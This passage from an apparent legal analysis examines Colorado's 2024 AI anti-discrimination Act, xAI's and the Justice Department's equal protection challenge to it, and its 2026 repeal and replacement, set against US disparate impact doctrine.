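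The repeal had some judicial support. In August 2024, Judge James Cain had barred the Environmental Protection Agency and the Justice Department from enforcing disparate impact rules under Title VI in Louisiana. But he relied mainly on the limits of the statute, and Title VII, unlike Title VI, expressly prohibits disparate impact. The administration maintains that disparate impact liability in general violates the Constitution, but no court has held that it does.

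### Colorado's 2024 Act

The first law about algorithms to face this argument was Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the Act made Colorado the first state to pass comprehensive AI regulation. It defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which using an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

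The Act placed duties on developers, who make AI systems, and on deployers, who use them for important decisions about matters like jobs, loans and housing. Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and complete regular impact assessments. Developers had to give deployers information about their systems and tell the state's attorney general when they learned that a system had caused, or had probably caused, algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

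The definition exempted the use of a system solely for self-testing "to identify, mitigate, or prevent discrimination". It also exempted the use of a system solely for expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

The Act did not require employers to reach a particular ratio or correct a model in a particular way. The employer with a thousand applicants might have met its duty by collecting better data or choosing another equally accurate model. The Act also provided that nothing in it restricted a developer's ability to comply with federal statutes, so a firm could not sensibly have read "reasonable care" as an instruction to set separate cutoffs by race.

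If "unlawful" in the Act referred to existing discrimination law, a disparity that an employer could justify as job-related was not algorithmic discrimination. But the Act did not explain the word, so a cautious company might have reduced every disparity it found rather than risk a court later rejecting its justification. Polis raised a similar worry when he signed the bill, observing that discrimination laws generally target intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated results regardless of intent.

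### xAI's lawsuit and the Justice Department

The legislature postponed the Act until June 30, 2026. On April 9, 2026, xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. Most of xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concerns freedom of speech. The company argued that the Act would force it to change Grok's answers to fit the state's views. It also claimed that the Act regulated business outside Colorado and was too vague. Its final claim was that the Act denied equal protection.

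That claim was mainly about the diversity exemption. xAI argued that a developer could either build an accurate system and risk liability for its disparities, or build one to increase diversity and be exempt, so the state was rewarding racial preference. The company cited *Croson* to argue that Colorado had identified no specific past discrimination to remedy and had no strong basis in evidence for a racial remedy. It also cited *Students for Fair Admissions* to argue that the exemption had no logical end point.

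xAI's argument reads the exemption too broadly. The exemption covered expanding a pool, and an employer can expand its pool of applicants by advertising more widely, without preferring anybody in it. The court in *Duffy v. Wolle*, the case about a national recruitment drive, treated that as harmless. xAI's argument is stronger for customers and participants, because a lender could describe approving more borrowers from one group as expanding its pool of customers, and the Act did not clearly forbid that reading. When xAI quoted the exemptions, it left out the one for self-testing, which fits poorly with the claim that developers could escape liability only by favouring diversity.

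The passage closest to Barocas and Selbst's argument appears outside the equal protection claim. In arguing that the Act burdened interstate commerce for little benefit, xAI wrote that developers might "incidentally overcorrect" and so cause the discrimination the Act was meant to prevent. This claim is more modest than Barocas and Selbst's, since they thought that any correction might be disparate treatment, not only one that goes too far.

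The United States asked to join the case on xAI's side on April 24, and Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. It was the first time the Justice Department had intervened against a state's AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The decision did not depend on the merits, because a federal statute gives the government an unconditional right to join an equal protection case if the attorney general certifies its public importance. Weiser did not oppose the request.

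The Justice Department (2026) objected to the diversity exemption, as xAI had, but also to the basic duty to prevent unintentional disparate impact. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the government's argument that deployers must monitor results and take corrective action without any court having found a violation. The government argued that real results will inevitably include disparities, so companies that fear liability will adjust their systems to eliminate them, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

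If a court accepted only the objection to the exemption, Colorado could have fixed the law by deleting one clause. Accepting the objection to the duty itself would invalidate nearly any law that makes companies respond to unintended disparities. That objection would also be hard to limit to algorithms, because an employer faces the same pressure when it checks an ordinary written test under Title VII.

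Kennedy recognised that pressure in *Inclusive Communities*, but he limited liability rather than abolishing it. A court following him would ask whether Colorado's law had comparable limits. The word "unlawful" might have supplied them by importing the causation requirement and the business necessity defence. The government's case would be strongest if the word imported neither and every measurable gap created a risk of penalties.

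### Repeal and replacement

No court reached any of these questions. On April 27, at the parties' request, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended the case and barred Weiser from enforcing the Act until 14 days after a ruling on a preliminary injunction that xAI had not yet requested. Four days later, Colorado's legislators introduced a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189. The House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate gave it final approval 34 to 1. Polis signed it on May 14, so the 2024 Act never took effect.

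The equal protection argument should not be credited with the repeal. Within weeks of the law's signing in 2024, Polis, Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, had promised to revise it. They were worried about the burden on business. Weiser called the law "really problematic" in August 2025, eight months before xAI sued. In CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, Rodriguez called the first law "pretty aggressive" and said he had perhaps been ahead of his time, but he did not describe it as discriminatory.

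The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the impact assessments and risk-management programmes. It also drops the definition of algorithmic discrimination, and with it the exemption that xAI attacked. From January 1, 2027, a company that uses automated technology to influence an important decision must tell people beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can ask the company to correct wrong personal data, though not a score or a prediction, and to have a trained human reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable.

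None of this requires anyone to reduce a disparity. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of the bill, adds that the new law divides fault between developers and deployers when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. Companies cannot shift that responsibility by contract. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) therefore suggests that firms may continue the assessments that the legislature no longer requires. A firm that tests its model to avoid liability will find disparities and have to decide what to do about them, so the law still leads companies towards the problem in *Ricci*, but less directly.

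The new duties may also help the 24 applicants from group A. Bent thought that displaced applicants would have trouble starting a lawsuit because they would know too little about the employer's software. In Colorado they will be able to ask for the system's name, version number and developer, and the kinds of data it used. Companies must also keep records for three years, and the bill gives records of significant mitigation changes as an example. The 24 could use those records to show that the employer altered its model because of race, and applicants from group B could use them to show that the employer noticed a disparity and did nothing.

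Weiser's department published draft rules on October 6, 2026, and held a hearing on October 26. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Three advocacy groups (EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay) asked for stronger rules.

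The court's order may still give companies the delay. It covers any law that replaced the 2024 Act in the same legislative session, and its wording does not limit the protection to xAI. The company must file its request for an injunction, with an amended complaint if it needs one, within 28 days of the final rules. The rules are due by January 1, 2027, so xAI will have to file by the end of that month if the department meets its deadline. As of mid-November 2026, the case was open but suspended, with no ruling on the merits. Unless xAI and the government find something in the new law that pushes companies to correct their algorithms by race, their equal protection claims seem likely to be moot.

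In July 2026 the Trump administration published a proposal directed at state AI laws it considers ideological. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the proposal mentioned Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which had already been repealed.

### The 2016 prediction and the replies to it

The government's complaint closely follows Barocas and Selbst's reasoning about their imagined audit law, under which monitoring reveals a disparity and so leads to a race-conscious correction. They used this reasoning to suggest that discrimination law might need rethinking if it was to deal with unfair algorithms, while the government uses it to try to stop states from addressing them.

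Barocas and Selbst correctly predicted that someone would bring the argument against a law of this kind. They expected the constitutional difficulty mainly where engineers could not fix a model and the law simply demanded different proportions. The Justice Department went further and objected to a duty of reasonable care, which a company could often have met by repairing a faulty model. Colorado changed its law before a court ruled on the objection, so whether a court would agree is as uncertain as it was in 2016.

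Colorado has not answered the argument in court, because the suspension came before Weiser's reply to xAI's complaint, which was due in June 2026. Other states have responded with laws and rules of their own. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected class, or to use postal codes as a proxy for one. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact rules that extend to automated hiring tools. The Illinois rule on postal codes is the kind of remedy Kennedy favoured, because it removes a doubtful variable for everybody and sets no target.

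Civil rights groups, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, answered the 2025 executive order by pointing out that a president cannot repeal a statute. They also dispute the order's description of the law. They argue that disparate impact liability requires an employer to justify a barrier or find a better way to choose, not to produce equal results. This, they say, should help qualified people whom a poor test would have missed. *Griggs* supports their account, since Duke Power lost for failing to show that its diploma rule was related to the work.

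Their reply works well for the law as Congress wrote it, which allows a defence for any practice that the job requires, but it doesn't fully address incentives. A company that cannot tell whether its justification would satisfy a court may find it cheaper to aim for a safe ratio, as Kennedy feared in both *Ricci* and *Inclusive Communities*. A legislature could reduce that incentive by stating that an unexplained gap is not a violation, that a company may keep the most accurate model it can reasonably find, and that it must compare models before it scores anyone. Such a law would require fewer corrections than Colorado's first Act seemed to, and those it did require would be much easier to defend.
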